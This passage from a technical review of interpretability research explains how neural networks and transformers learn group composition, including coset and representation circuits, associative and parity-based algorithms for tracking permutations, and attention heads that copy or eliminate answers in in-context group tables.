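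They tried this on 100 networks trained on S_5. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 products. For about half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of those differed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. Yet the neurons in all the networks were tied to both representations and cosets, so these ties don't fully explain how a network gets its answers.

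A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. A poor guarantee can also come from a loose calculation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so this result doesn't rule out the coset account. However, the account doesn't specify which values a neuron should give to the different cosets, or explain why each neuron keeps to a single representation.

### Two groups with the same characters

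In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brook compared two different groups with the same *character table*, which lists the value of every irreducible character on every conjugacy class. Characters alone therefore can't explain any difference in how a network treats the two groups. The first group is D_52, the symmetries of a regular 52-gon. The second is the dicyclic group of the same size. It has the same 52 rotations, but in place of reflections it has elements that give a half turn when applied twice.

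Brook trained a small one-layer transformer on 40% of each table, with 138 random seeds per group.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | 104 | 104 |
| One- and two-dimensional irreducible representations | 4 and 25 | 4 and 25 |
| Subgroups with two elements | 53 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional representations that need complex numbers | 0 | 13 |
| Runs that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
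| Median epoch of generalisation | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Average matrix-versus-trace gap | 0.063 | 0.038 |

The 13 representations that need complex numbers are called *quaternionic*. Their traces are real, so the character table doesn't reveal them.

The evidence against cosets comes from probes. For each of seven subgroups, Brook trained a probe to read the product's coset from the network's internal state. The probes often reached 100% accuracy, but on average they did no better than a reference built only from the few representations the network concentrated on. Brook concludes that cosets add nothing beyond the representations. A feed-forward network gave a similar result, though for the dihedral group the probes did slightly better than the reference on average, and the confidence interval for the difference only just included zero.

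This conclusion is limited because all seven subgroups are *normal*, meaning that x·h·x⁻¹ is in the subgroup for every h in the subgroup and every x in the group. Apart from parity, Stander and colleagues' neurons in S_5 use subgroups that are not normal, and the dihedral group's 52 reflection subgroups aren't normal either. Also, if Wu and colleagues are right, a neuron's cosets and its representation describe the same values, so neither should contain information that the other lacks.

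The matrix-versus-trace gap is the share of the logits' variance that full matrices explain but characters don't. Brook expected the gap to be smaller for the dihedral group, but it was larger (p = 0.0019), and Brook has no explanation for this. The difference loses significance without the ten largest dihedral values, so it depends on a minority of seeds. Brook does not claim to have shown that the networks multiply matrices.

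Brook couldn't run a causal test at this size. The test would have deleted everything in the internal state that cosets can't express, but the directions used to separate cosets already filled all 64 dimensions. A network four times as wide would leave room. In four runs per group with wide networks, the dicyclic group was about as fast to learn as the dihedral group, so its slower learning may depend on width.

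Brook notes that neither account predicts a difference in learning speed, but ρ-sets suggest a reason for the difference. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic representations, only the identity leaves any non-zero vector in place. The smallest ρ-set for each of these therefore has 104 vectors, one for each element, compared with 52 for a faithful dihedral representation, and a complete circuit would need four times as many neurons. These networks are too small for a complete circuit of either kind, so this is at most a hint of why the quaternionic representations formed last during training.

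The same fact allows a sharper test of the coset account. If a neuron's input is constant on the cosets of a subgroup with more than one element, it can't contain any part of those 12 representations. A network that has learned the dicyclic table needs at least one of the 13, because the group's other representations all give the half turn the same matrix as the identity. If neurons in the feed-forward networks relied on any of the 12, cosets could not explain those neurons.

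### What training provably finds

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that representations can arise from training. Each neuron starts with random weights, which mix all the irreducible representations of the group. Under the proof's assumptions, training drives the neuron, with probability 1, to a single non-trivial representation and its complex conjugate. The neuron's matrix of coefficients for that representation also shrinks to rank one, so the input from an element g depends on ρ(g) through a single pair of directions, as in Wu and colleagues' circuits.

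The assumptions are strong:

- The neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU.
- The network trains on the complete table, so the proof doesn't address unseen products or grokking.
- The outputs start out so small that a simpler formula can stand in for the usual loss.
- The weight vectors have a fixed length while their directions are learned, and a second stage of training adjusts the size of each neuron's contribution.

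The paper also proves that a sufficiently wide network gives the right answer the highest score when the group is commutative and has no non-trivial real-valued irreducible representations, as with Z_n for odd n. The scores also have smaller peaks at a·a and b·b, which is why the pizza method for modular addition depends on the distance between a and b. For non-commutative groups, the evidence for perfect accuracy is experimental and comes from a group with 21 elements.

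The experiments also show that the representations a network uses depend on the set-up. In a wide network trained on S_4, higher-dimensional representations occupied more of the neurons because random starting weights contain more of these representations. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 ReLU networks with 128 neurons, the six-dimensional representation of S_5 never appeared.

The theorem supports the representation account's claim that each neuron specialises in one representation. But it gives no reason to expect cosets, because it leaves the pair of directions free. In the standard representation of S_5, every permutation except the identity moves a randomly chosen direction, so a neuron that used it could take 120 different values instead of five. Something else must push ReLU networks towards the special directions that produce cosets, perhaps ReLU itself or weight decay. Training on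 S_5 with networks that square their inputs would help to find out. If they composed permutations correctly without coset neurons, the task would not require cosets, and their presence in ReLU networks would be a result of the network's design.

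## Long products of permutations: associativity and the parity shortcut

A network can learn the products of two permutations as a table. There are far too many possible sequences of a hundred permutations to do the same for them, and small language models have too few layers to multiply a hundred permutations one at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated how transformers handle such sequences. Their models had to output the product of all the permutations so far at every position.

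The study used a million sequences of 100 permutations from S_3 and S_5, with 90% for training. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained to predict ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 or started from random weights. Li and colleagues chose the task because many problems of tracking a changing situation reduce to composing permutations of five objects.

### Grouping without reordering

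Take four permutations from S_3: s, t, r and s again. As before, s swaps the first two places and t swaps the last two, while r moves the first letter to the end. Carrying them out one at a time gives:

| Step | s | t | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC has become | BAC | BCA | CAB | ACB |

Because composition is associative, a network can also combine the permutations in pairs. The first pair, s·t, turns ABC into BCA, as r does. The second pair, r·s, turns ABC into CBA, swapping the outer letters. Applying the first result and then the second turns ABC into BCA and then ACB, as before. The network can work out both pairs at the same time, so it needs two rounds instead of three. But it has to keep the pairs in order, since (r·s)·(s·t) gives BAC.

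Each round halves the number of factors, so a product of T permutations takes about log₂ T rounds, or seven for T = 100. To get the running product at every position, let h(t, l) be the product stored at position t after layer l, starting with the single permutation at that position. Each layer then computes

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1).

For example, position 8 holds the product of the latest two permutations after one layer, the latest four after two layers, and all eight after three.

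Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, calculated what a network pays for not having this depth. A two-layer network has to combine all k elements at once, and the number of neurons it needs for an exact answer grows exponentially with k. For a cyclic group with N elements, their construction uses

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊N/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊N/2⌋ is N/2 rounded down. For Z_11, that is 30 neurons for two elements and 1,120 for six. The results of 2,205 training runs were consistent with this formula. Marchetti and colleagues also built networks that avoid the exponential cost: a recurrent network, which composes the elements one at a time, and a deep network, which combines neighbours in about log₂ k layers. They did not show that training finds the deep solution. For the recurrent network, they found partial evidence that it does, in runs on products of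 cyclic groups.

### Parity as a partial answer

The order of the factors affects the product but not its parity. The product is odd exactly when an odd number of its factors are odd. In the example, s, t and s are odd and r is even, so the product is odd in any order. Two different orders gave ACB and BAC, which are both odd. A network can therefore find the parity by counting the odd permutations, without tracking their positions.

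Counting the odd permutations in a sequence gives the parity of their product but doesn't determine the rest of it. No other sum that ignores order can do so either, because the one-dimensional representations of S_3 and S_5 distinguish permutations only by parity.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many candidates for the product remain once a network knows everything about it that does not depend on the order of the factors. This number is defined for any finite group. In the table, A_n is the group of even permutations of n objects, and A_4 × Z_5 consists of pairs with one element from A_4 and one from Z_5.

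| Group | Elements | Candidates left | Accuracy from guessing among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_60 | 60 | 1 | 100% |
| S_3 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| A_4 × Z_5 | 60 | 4 | 25% |
| S_5 | 120 | 60 | 1.7% |
| A_5 | 60 | 60 | 1.7% |

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to give the product of a whole sequence in a single pass. At length 128, accuracy was 100% for Z_60 and 25% for A_4 × Z_5, exactly the values in the table. For A_4 × Z_5, the models learned only the commutative part. An exact method with a fixed number of layers exists for that group, so the low accuracy isn't a limit of the architecture.

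### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues described four algorithms a transformer might use to compute running products, and worked out what a researcher would observe inside a model using each one.

- The *sequential* algorithm adds one permutation per layer, so after l layers only about the first l running products are complete.
- The *parallel* algorithm finishes every running product within a fixed number of layers, whatever the length.
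- The *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring blocks, and the blocks double in length with each layer.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm finds the parity of every running product in a few early layers, then uses doubling blocks to find the remaining information.

At each layer, Li and colleagues trained one linear probe to read the running product and another to read its parity. The share of products that the first probe can read should rise linearly with depth for the sequential algorithm, jump to 100% at a fixed depth for the parallel one, and double with each layer for the other two. Only the parity-associative algorithm should let the parity probe reach 100% early, long before the product probe does.

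The second set of predictions comes from *prefix patching*, a form of activation patching. Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. Since every permutation has an inverse, changing the first one always changes the final product. They then repeated the second run, but at one layer they replaced the internal states of the first few positions with those from the first run. Let D be the log-probability of the first run's answer minus that of the second run's answer. The measure is

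restoration = [D(patched run) − D(second run)] / [D(first run) − D(second run)],

which is 1 if patching fully restores the first run's answer and 0 if it has no effect.

This locates the information about the first permutation as it moves towards the last position. In the associative algorithm with eight permutations, the last position depends on the first permutation through position 2 after one layer, through position 4 after two, and holds the information itself after three. A patch must therefore reach at least that far. The table gives the shortest prefix that restores the answer in ideal versions of three algorithms, assuming that the parallel one finishes in two layers:

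| Layers completed before the patch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An 8 means that the last position already has the information, so patching only earlier positions does nothing.

For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether the two answers have the same parity. If they do, the pattern matches that of the associative algorithm. If they don't, the last position fixes the wrong parity in the early layers, so a later patch can restore the remaining information but the model still gives an answer of the wrong parity. Averaging over both cases produces a region in which patching restores about half of the difference.

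### Two algorithms in the trained models

Only the associative and parity-associative signatures appeared, each on both S_3 and S_5. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising, because a 12-layer model processing one permutation per layer could complete only about the first 13 of 100 products. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative for S_3, where such an algorithm exists.

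The probes and the patching always agreed on which of the two algorithms a model used, though they measure different things and could easily have disagreed. Li and colleagues caution that the signatures are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so a model may differ from the ideal version in ways these tests don't detect.

Separate evidence comes from attention. Some early heads in the parity-associative models attended almost exclusively to odd permutations, as a model would need to do to count them. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones. These are the highest scores in the models they examined:

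| Group | Parity-associative model | Associative model |
|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 90.1% | 3.3% |
| S_5 | 83.6% | 5.9% |

A head that attended to the even permutations would score near zero, even though counting those works as well as counting the odd ones when the sequence length is known. The low scores therefore don't rule out parity counting in the associative models, but the patching results are evidence against it, because the pattern was the same whether or not the two answers had the same parity.

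In the parity-associative models for S_3, the states for the six products formed a triangular prism, with even permutations at one triangular end and odd permutations at the other. The three edges between the ends paired each even permutation with an odd one, and these pairings varied from model to model. In a model for S_5, the states formed four clusters for even products and four for odd products, according to where the first object ended up. Ignoring parity, three of the four clusters each match a single coset of the kind that Stander and colleagues found in feed-forward networks. The fourth combines two cosets because the model grouped places 4 and 5 together.

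Both types of model were nearly perfect up to a certain length, usually close to that of the training sequences, and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the product and on its parity fell below this threshold together, whereas in parity-associative models the product failed first and the parity remained correct on longer sequences. So the parity-associative algorithm is less reliable because of the way these models compute the remainder, not because of the parity count.

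### What decides which algorithm a model learns

Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different algorithms. Across many runs on S_3, GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and towards the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

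The two types diverged early in training. Associative models improved on products and parities together, while parity-associative models learned the parity for all 100 positions before the products. The parity-associative models also tended to learn more slowly and finish with a higher loss. In their larger comparisons, Li and colleagues used this difference to classify models after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full set of probes and patches. The proportions of each type therefore depend on that early classification.

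A preliminary task could settle the choice:

| Preliminary training | Algorithm learned afterwards on S_3 |
|---|---|
| Predicting the parity of the product | parity-associative |
| Predicting the next symbol in documents with four artificial "topics" | associative |
| Predicting random symbols | no change in the proportions |

Even text-trained Pythia models, which otherwise favoured the associative algorithm, used the parity shortcut after training on the parity task. The topic task used the six permutations of S_3 as its vocabulary, with some more likely under each topic, and it made the parity shortcut less likely with two different sets of topics. The random control rules out mere familiarity with the symbols as the cause, but it isn't clear why learning topics should have this effect.

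In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 permutations, then 25, 50 and 100. They expected the short sequences to make parity less useful and so favour the associative algorithm. Two models learned that algorithm, and three learned the one that uses parity. After training at length 25, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that had learned the associative algorithm could handle length 50 before training on it.

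Marchetti and colleagues offer a possible reason for learning parity first. They prove that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. When each element has its own input, the pull towards a real representation of dimension d is proportional to

d^(−(k−1)/2)

for a product of k elements. Parity has dimension 1, so its value is always 1. The two-dimensional representation of S_3 has a value of 0.71 for two elements but only 0.25 for five. In experiments on D_3, which is S_3 under another name, the delay between learning parity and learning the two-dimensional representation grew as k rose from 2 to 5. The starting weights also grew with k, however, so length was not the only thing that changed. Nor does the theory cover transformers, and it can't explain the associative models, which don't learn parity first.

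### Shortcuts that can be exact

The associative algorithm is a shortcut in the sense of *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022), which uses the term for a solution that needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. Such a solution can still answer every question correctly, whereas an order-blind representation saves effort by discarding information that some operations need.

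Their theory concerns finite automata, machines with a fixed set of states in which each input q moves the machine from one state to the next:

state_t = δ(state_(t−1), q_t).

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with about log T layers and moderate width can simulate any finite automaton for T steps. A running product of permutations is one example, where the state is the product so far. The method again combines neighbouring steps, which works even when the steps have no inverses, because composing functions is always associative.

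For some automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. S_3 shows how. Every permutation in S_3 consists of k uses of r followed by either one s or none. Moving an s past an r reverses the r, since s·r = r⁻¹·s. A network can therefore collect all the r's at the front if it reverses the sign of those that have an odd number of odd permutations before them:

| | s | t | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
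| Uses of r | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd permutations before it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Signed contribution | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the product is odd. The product is therefore r·r·s, which turns ABC into BCA, then CAB, then ACB. However long the sequence is, the calculation takes one round of counting to find the signs and one sum. A parity-associative model for S_3 already has the parities after its early layers and could finish this way, but the patching results indicate that it instead combines blocks that double in size.

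This method works because S_3 breaks down into commutative layers. Parity is one layer, and the three even permutations form a commutative group. A group that breaks down completely in this way is *solvable*. S_4 is also solvable, but S_5 is not, because its even permutations form A_5, and order-free adding gives no information about a product of permutations in A_5. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate automata whose groups are all solvable with a number of layers that doesn't depend on T. If an automaton has a group that isn't solvable, no such transformer of reasonable width and precision exists, unless two classes of parallel computation that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

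To see what training finds, Liu and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2 on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 steps and between 1 and 16 layers. The table gives the best accuracy among 20 runs, averaged over all positions:

| Group | Solvable | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | yes | 47.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A_4 | yes | 49.1% | 82.3% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
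| S_4 | yes | 22.0% | 44.8% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| A_5 | no | 32.5% | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| S_5 | no | 14.6% | 28.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |

The models learned shortcuts, since 13 layers are far too few for 100 separate steps. But the table doesn't show the predicted division between solvable and non-solvable groups, because A_5, which is non-solvable, needed fewer layers than the solvable groups A_4 and S_4. We can't tell from one sequence length whether the required depth grows with length, and the groups also differed in which permutations appeared as inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that A_5 may have been easier than A_4 because each of its answers carries more information. Training was also unstable, and with nine layers the median run on S_5 reached only 40.1%.

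Other experiments did vary the length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* found a strong correlation (r² = 0.93) between a trained transformer's depth and the logarithm of the length it could handle, as the theory predicts. On A_5, He and colleagues found that the running product stayed correct for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Each added layer nearly doubled that length between two and four layers, but increased it by only about 40% between four and eight.

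### Longer sequences and unfamiliar counts

Liu and colleagues found that the learned shortcuts were fragile outside the training conditions. They trained transformers to track the parity of the number of 1s in strings of 40 random bits. Accuracy fell on strings of the same length when the share of 1s moved away from one half, probably because the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd or even. Only about one in 900 strings of 40 fair bits contains ten or fewer 1s, so such a count rarely occurs at the end of a training string. Tests that varied the number of 1s supported this explanation.

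Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but didn't solve the problem. A recurrent network that updated its state one bit at a time had perfect accuracy in both tests.

More recent work suggests that this weakness is general. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. Earlier experiments indicate that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on a task only if C-RASP can express it. C-RASP cannot express any finite group with more than one element, which rules out parity, the simplest case. A transformer can therefore have a method that computes parity exactly up to a given length but fails on longer inputs.

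*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports a related problem within the range of training lengths. On S_5, transformers seemed to learn a largely separate solution for each length. These models had to give only the final product, whereas Li and colleagues' models had to give the product at every position, which trains all shorter lengths at the same time.

Transformers can avoid these failures by writing down the intermediate results. Liu and colleagues let the model read its own earlier states and changed its attention to favour recent tokens so that it would use them. The model then tracked parity perfectly on unfamiliar counts and longer strings. In He and colleagues' experiments on A_5, four-layer models that wrote out every running product reached 100% accuracy at all lengths up to 128. With filler in place of the written products, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%,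 about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

Models that wrote out the running product only at regular intervals did no better than guessing. Limited depth can't fully explain this, because four-layer models tracked about 30 elements in one pass when training supplied the answer at every position. When the gaps between written products were short, the models more likely failed because training gave them no answers for the steps in between.

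## Symbols whose meaning changes in every sequence

In the group experiments so far, each symbol kept its meaning throughout training, so a network could store useful information, such as an angle, in the symbol's embedding. Todd and colleagues prevented this by changing what the symbols mean in every sequence. The letter g may be the identity in one sequence and a quarter turn of a square in the next, so a network can work out its meaning only from the products earlier in that sequence.

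### The task

Each sequence is a list of 200 *facts* such as gk=m, which means g·k = m. To generate a sequence, Todd and colleagues pick one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total, randomly assign each element its own letter, and then sample products. The groups are Z_3 to Z_10 and the dihedral groups D_3, D_4 and D_5, so eight of the eleven are commutative. The main model is a transformer with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of 1,024 numbers. It reads about 1,000 tokens per sequence and learns to predict each next token, including the letter after every = sign.

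Many of these questions are easy because they repeat earlier facts. After 200 facts, about 90% of questions have already appeared in the same or the swapped order, compared with 45% after 50 facts. On the stricter test, which withholds both orders, accuracy stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. Larger groups need longer sequences, with accuracy levelling off after 75 to 100 facts on D_3 and D_4 but only after about 200 on D_5.

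A transformer can still use stored arithmetic when letters change meaning in every sequence. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences like c = 1, b = 17, b + 19, with addition modulo 59. Only the letters change meaning between sequences, not the numbers. The network fetches the number assigned to each letter and passes it to the same feed-forward layer that adds plain numbers, whose neurons show the wave patterns of the rotation method. The input to that layer is close to a sum of two vectors, one per operand, and Exoo and colleagues recovered the right answer from this sum alone 99.94% of the time. The sum is the same in either order, which is consistent with the network's 99.6% accuracy when letters appeared on a side of the plus sign where they had never appeared in training.

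The letters in the group task don't stand for fixed numbers, so the model has no stored values to retrieve. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast in ranking tasks, where networks use stored geometry for familiar items and step-by-step rules for new relations given in context.

### Five ways to find a product

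Suppose that k, m, p and t stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in Z_4, and that the sequence so far is

mm=p, pm=t, kt=t, tm=k, tp=m.

A reader who doesn't know what the letters mean can still answer several questions:

| Method | Question | Answer | How it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | pm= | t | The sequence contains pm=t |
| Swapped copying | mp= | t | The sequence contains pm=t |
| Identity | kp= | p | kt=t shows that k is the identity |
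| Cancellation | tt= | p | tm=k, tp=m and kt=t rule out k, m and t |
| Associativity | pp= | k | p·p = p·(m·m) = (p·m)·m = t·m = k |

The fourth method uses the *cancellation law*, which holds in every group. If y and z differ, then x·y and x·z differ, and so do y·x and z·x. Two different questions with the same left letter or the same right letter therefore can't have the same answer.

Todd and colleagues built a test set for each method, with sequences that contain the facts the method needs. Four of the sets leave out exact repeats of the question, and the sets for identity, cancellation and associativity also leave out the swapped fact. The model's accuracy depended on the number of facts in the sequence:

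| Test set | 5 facts | 10 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped copying | 92% | 89% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 57% | 75% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 40% |

With 50 facts, the model is nearly perfect on everything except associativity, where it scores 60%. Todd and colleagues interpret this score as partial learning of the law, but the model could get much of it by elimination. In the example, pm=t and tp=m rule out t and m as answers to pp. A network that guessed between the remaining two, k and p, would be right half the time without composing anything.

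Scores from other training runs also suggest the models don't depend much on associativity. A four-layer network scored 85.9% on the associativity test and an eight-layer network 51.6%, yet both scored 99.4% on the stricter test.

Accuracy on cancellation and associativity falls in long sequences, even though they contain more information. A likely reason is that long training sequences rarely require these methods. In 200 random facts from Z_3, the chance that a given product never appears is (8/9)²⁰⁰, less than one in ten billion, so the model gets almost no practice at working out a missing product. Consistent with this, accuracy on the stricter test for Z_3 began to fall after 25 facts.

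Todd and colleagues also wrote a program for each method and measured what share of questions it could answer, averaged over sequence lengths. They ran the programs in order and counted each question only for the first one that solved it. On ordinary sequences, exact copying solves 67.9% of questions and swapped copying another 12.1%. When neither kind of copying is possible, the identity rule solves 28.7%, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. These three total 84.7%, close to the model's average accuracy of 87.3% on the same kind of question.

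This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may answer a question differently from the program that covers it. The figure for swapped copying is probably too high, since the program for that method checks only whether the swapped fact is in the sequence, not whether its answer is right.

### A head that copies swapped answers

One attention head in the last layer, head 3.6, does most of the copying. Todd and colleagues found it by activation patching. They took each head's output from a sequence that contained an exact repeat of the question and put it into a sequence where copying was impossible. Head 3.6 raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. For swapped facts, head 3.6 had an effect of 0.48, and no other head had a strong effect.

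If the sequence contains an exact repeat, the head attends to its answer. If it contains only the swapped fact, the head attends to the = sign and the answer of that fact. If it contains neither, the head often attends to its own position and doesn't strongly promote any letter. The head also copies false facts. When Todd and colleagues inserted a false kc=j into a sequence that already contained kc=f, the head attended to both answers and promoted both.

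The head also copies swapped facts in groups where order matters. The letter it promoted most was the right answer to 97% of the swapped questions in sequences made only from cyclic groups, but to 32.5% in sequences made only from dihedral groups. The head copied just as consistently in the dihedral sequences, where the letter it promoted most was still the one it attended to most in 97% of cases.

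A swapped fact gives the right answer whenever the two elements commute. The share of pairs that commute is, as before, the number of conjugacy classes divided by the number of elements, which is 3/6 for D_3, 5/8 for D_4 and 4/10 for D_5. These shares include pairs (x, x), for which the swapped fact is an exact repeat. Without them, a group with N elements and k classes has (k − 1)N commuting pairs out of (N − 1)N, so the share falls to (k − 1)/(N − 1). Leaving out the identity, which commutes with everything, lowers the share further.

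| Group | All pairs | Two different elements | Two different elements, neither the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_3 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| D_4 | 62.5% | 57% | 43% |
| D_5 | 40% | 33% | 17% |

A score of 32.5% is about what a head would get if it always copied the swapped answer. The exact figure depends on the test's mixture of groups and questions. An even mixture of the three groups would give 43% with identity questions and 23% without them.

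Copying is much more likely to give the right answer across all eleven training groups. If each group supplies the same number of questions about two different elements, the swapped fact gives the right answer about 85% of the time. Training therefore reinforces copying in the head, even though the head doesn't distinguish groups where copying works from those where it doesn't.

### How the model could overrule the copied answer

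The whole model does better than its copying head. Todd and colleagues give no separate accuracy for pairs that don't commute, but the score on the swapped test limits how many of them the model could have got wrong. If the training groups were mixed evenly, about 15% of that test's questions would involve pairs that don't commute. A model that always copied would then score about 85%, while the real model scored 99% with 100 facts. Even if all its errors were on those pairs, it would still get more than 90% of them right.

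On their project page, Todd and colleagues say that the model's other mechanisms "refine the prediction" when copying fails. They don't show which one does so, but cancellation could. Take D_3, and let b, c and u be its three reflections and h and j its two rotations other than the identity, labelled so that

bc=h, cb=j and bu=j.

Suppose the question is bc= and the sequence contains cb=j. The copying head promotes j, which is wrong. But if the sequence also contains bu=j, that rules out j, because multiplying b by two different letters can't give the same result.

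This works for any x and y that don't commute. In a group, every element occurs exactly once among the products that start with x, so the wrong answer y·x must equal x·z for some z other than y. A long enough sequence will contain that fact, which rules out y·x as the answer. If x and y do commute, y·x is the right answer and no fact can rule it out. Copying the swapped answer unless another fact excludes it therefore works in any group, given enough facts.

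The scores are consistent with this explanation. On the swapped test, the model scored about 90% with five or ten facts, when the sequence may not contain the fact that rules out a wrong copy, and 98% with 50 facts. Exact copying was perfect at every length. But the model might instead detect from longer sequences that a group isn't commutative, and give less weight to swapped facts. Removing the heads that carry out cancellation could help decide between these explanations. If those heads make the correction, the model should go back to answering with the copied letter for pairs that don't commute.

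### Promoting both letters and demoting the identity

Kvinge and colleagues found no sign of a special rule for the identity in networks with fixed symbols, but this model has one. The difference may be partly because the identity appears more often in this model's training data. It is a factor in 56% of the products in a group of three elements and 19% in a group of ten, but only 2% in Z_100. When letters change meaning in every sequence, a network also can't rely on adding angles instead.

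Different heads carry out the two parts of the rule. Take the question kp= again, where k is the identity. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both letters in the question, k and p. Head 3.6, the same head that copies answers, attends to earlier facts that show k is the identity, such as kt=t, and lowers the score of k, leaving p as the answer.

In a group, a single fact such as kt = t is enough to show that k is the identity. If e is the identity, then et = t as well, so k = e by cancellation. Outside groups, this reasoning can fail. In multiplication modulo 6, for example, 4 × 2 = 2 but 4 × 1 = 4, so 4 leaves 2 unchanged without being the identity.

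Todd and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal state that controls the promotion. They recorded the output of the last attention layer at the = sign and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these outputs varied most. Questions with an identity element were clearly separate from the rest along the main direction, v, whatever the letters or the group. The researchers then took 5,000 sequences that ended in a question xy= without an identity element, and tried to make the model treat the question as if it had one. They added 5v to the state, replaced one of the 200 facts with a false one, or did both.

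| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add 5v | The model answers x or y in 99.2% of cases |
| Add 5v, with a false fact that makes x look like the identity | It answers y in 96.1% |
| Add 5v, with a false fact that makes y look like the identity | It answers x in 79.6% |
| Insert a false fact, but move the state away from the identity questions | It gives the correct product in 97.0% |

Adding 5v alone promoted both letters about equally, so this direction controls the promotion but not the choice between them. The false fact determined the choice by triggering the demotion. It isn't clear why the rule worked less well when the false identity was on the right.

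Without any steering, a false identity fact often led the model to answer with one of the two letters in the question. Some of the other 199 facts would almost always contradict the false one by showing that x, the supposed identity, changes other elements. So the model seems to respond to the pattern of a single fact, which is reliable as long as every fact is true and the operation forms a group.

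### Choosing an answer by elimination

For other questions, the model combines two sets of letters. The *closure* set contains the letters that have appeared in facts with either letter of the question, and so must belong to the same group. The *cancellation* set contains the answers that the cancellation law rules out. If the sequence is long enough, the closure set contains only one letter that is not in the cancellation set.

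Several heads contribute to the cancellation set. Head 3.2 gives 74.4% of its attention to the answers of facts with the same left letter as the question, and lowers the scores of those answers. Head 3.4 gives 57.1% of its attention to the answers of facts with the same right letter, and lowers their scores too.

To test whether the model combines two sets, Todd and colleagues looked for a part of its state that represents only the closure set. They trained a 16-dimensional subspace, then copied that part of the state from one sequence into another. If the model combines the sets, it should answer with the letter that is in the first sequence's closure set but not in the second's cancellation set. It did so in 99.8% of cases. Because the researchers trained the subspace to produce this result, the high score shows that the state can be divided this way, but not that the model's own computation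 uses exactly these 16 dimensions.

A similar subspace for the cancellation set worked nearly perfectly, but only when the sequences didn't end in identity questions. With those questions included, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, and almost all the failures involved the identity. This is further evidence that the model handles identity questions with a separate mechanism.

### The order in which the skills appear

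The skills appeared in the same order across random seeds and model sizes. The model first learned where the = signs and commas go. It then learned closure, so it could guess among the letters of the right group, and began to promote both letters of the question. At this stage it got about 50% of the identity questions right, as expected of a model that can't yet tell which of the two letters to reject.

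The next sharp drop in the loss came when the model learned exact copying, and swapped copying followed. Only after that did the model improve on identity and cancellation questions, gradually and at the same time. Todd and colleagues suggest that these two skills develop together because both involve lowering the scores of certain letters. The model learned associativity last.

The model therefore learned to copy swapped facts before it learned to eliminate wrong answers. If elimination corrects the copying head, then for part of training the model should give the copied answer for most pairs that don't commute. Scoring these pairs separately at each stage would show whether that happens.

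A smaller network, with vectors of 256 numbers instead of 1,024, may have stopped at about this point. It copied exact repeats perfectly and scored 87.5% on the swapped test, close to the 85% expected from copying without any correction. It scored only 61.3% on the stricter test, where copying is impossible.

Models went further beyond copying when their training sequences mixed more groups. They generalised sooner and did better on the stricter test, even though their training loss was higher. When a sequence uses only one group, the same facts recur more often, so the model can answer more questions by copying and gains less from learning anything else.

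### Tables that are not groups

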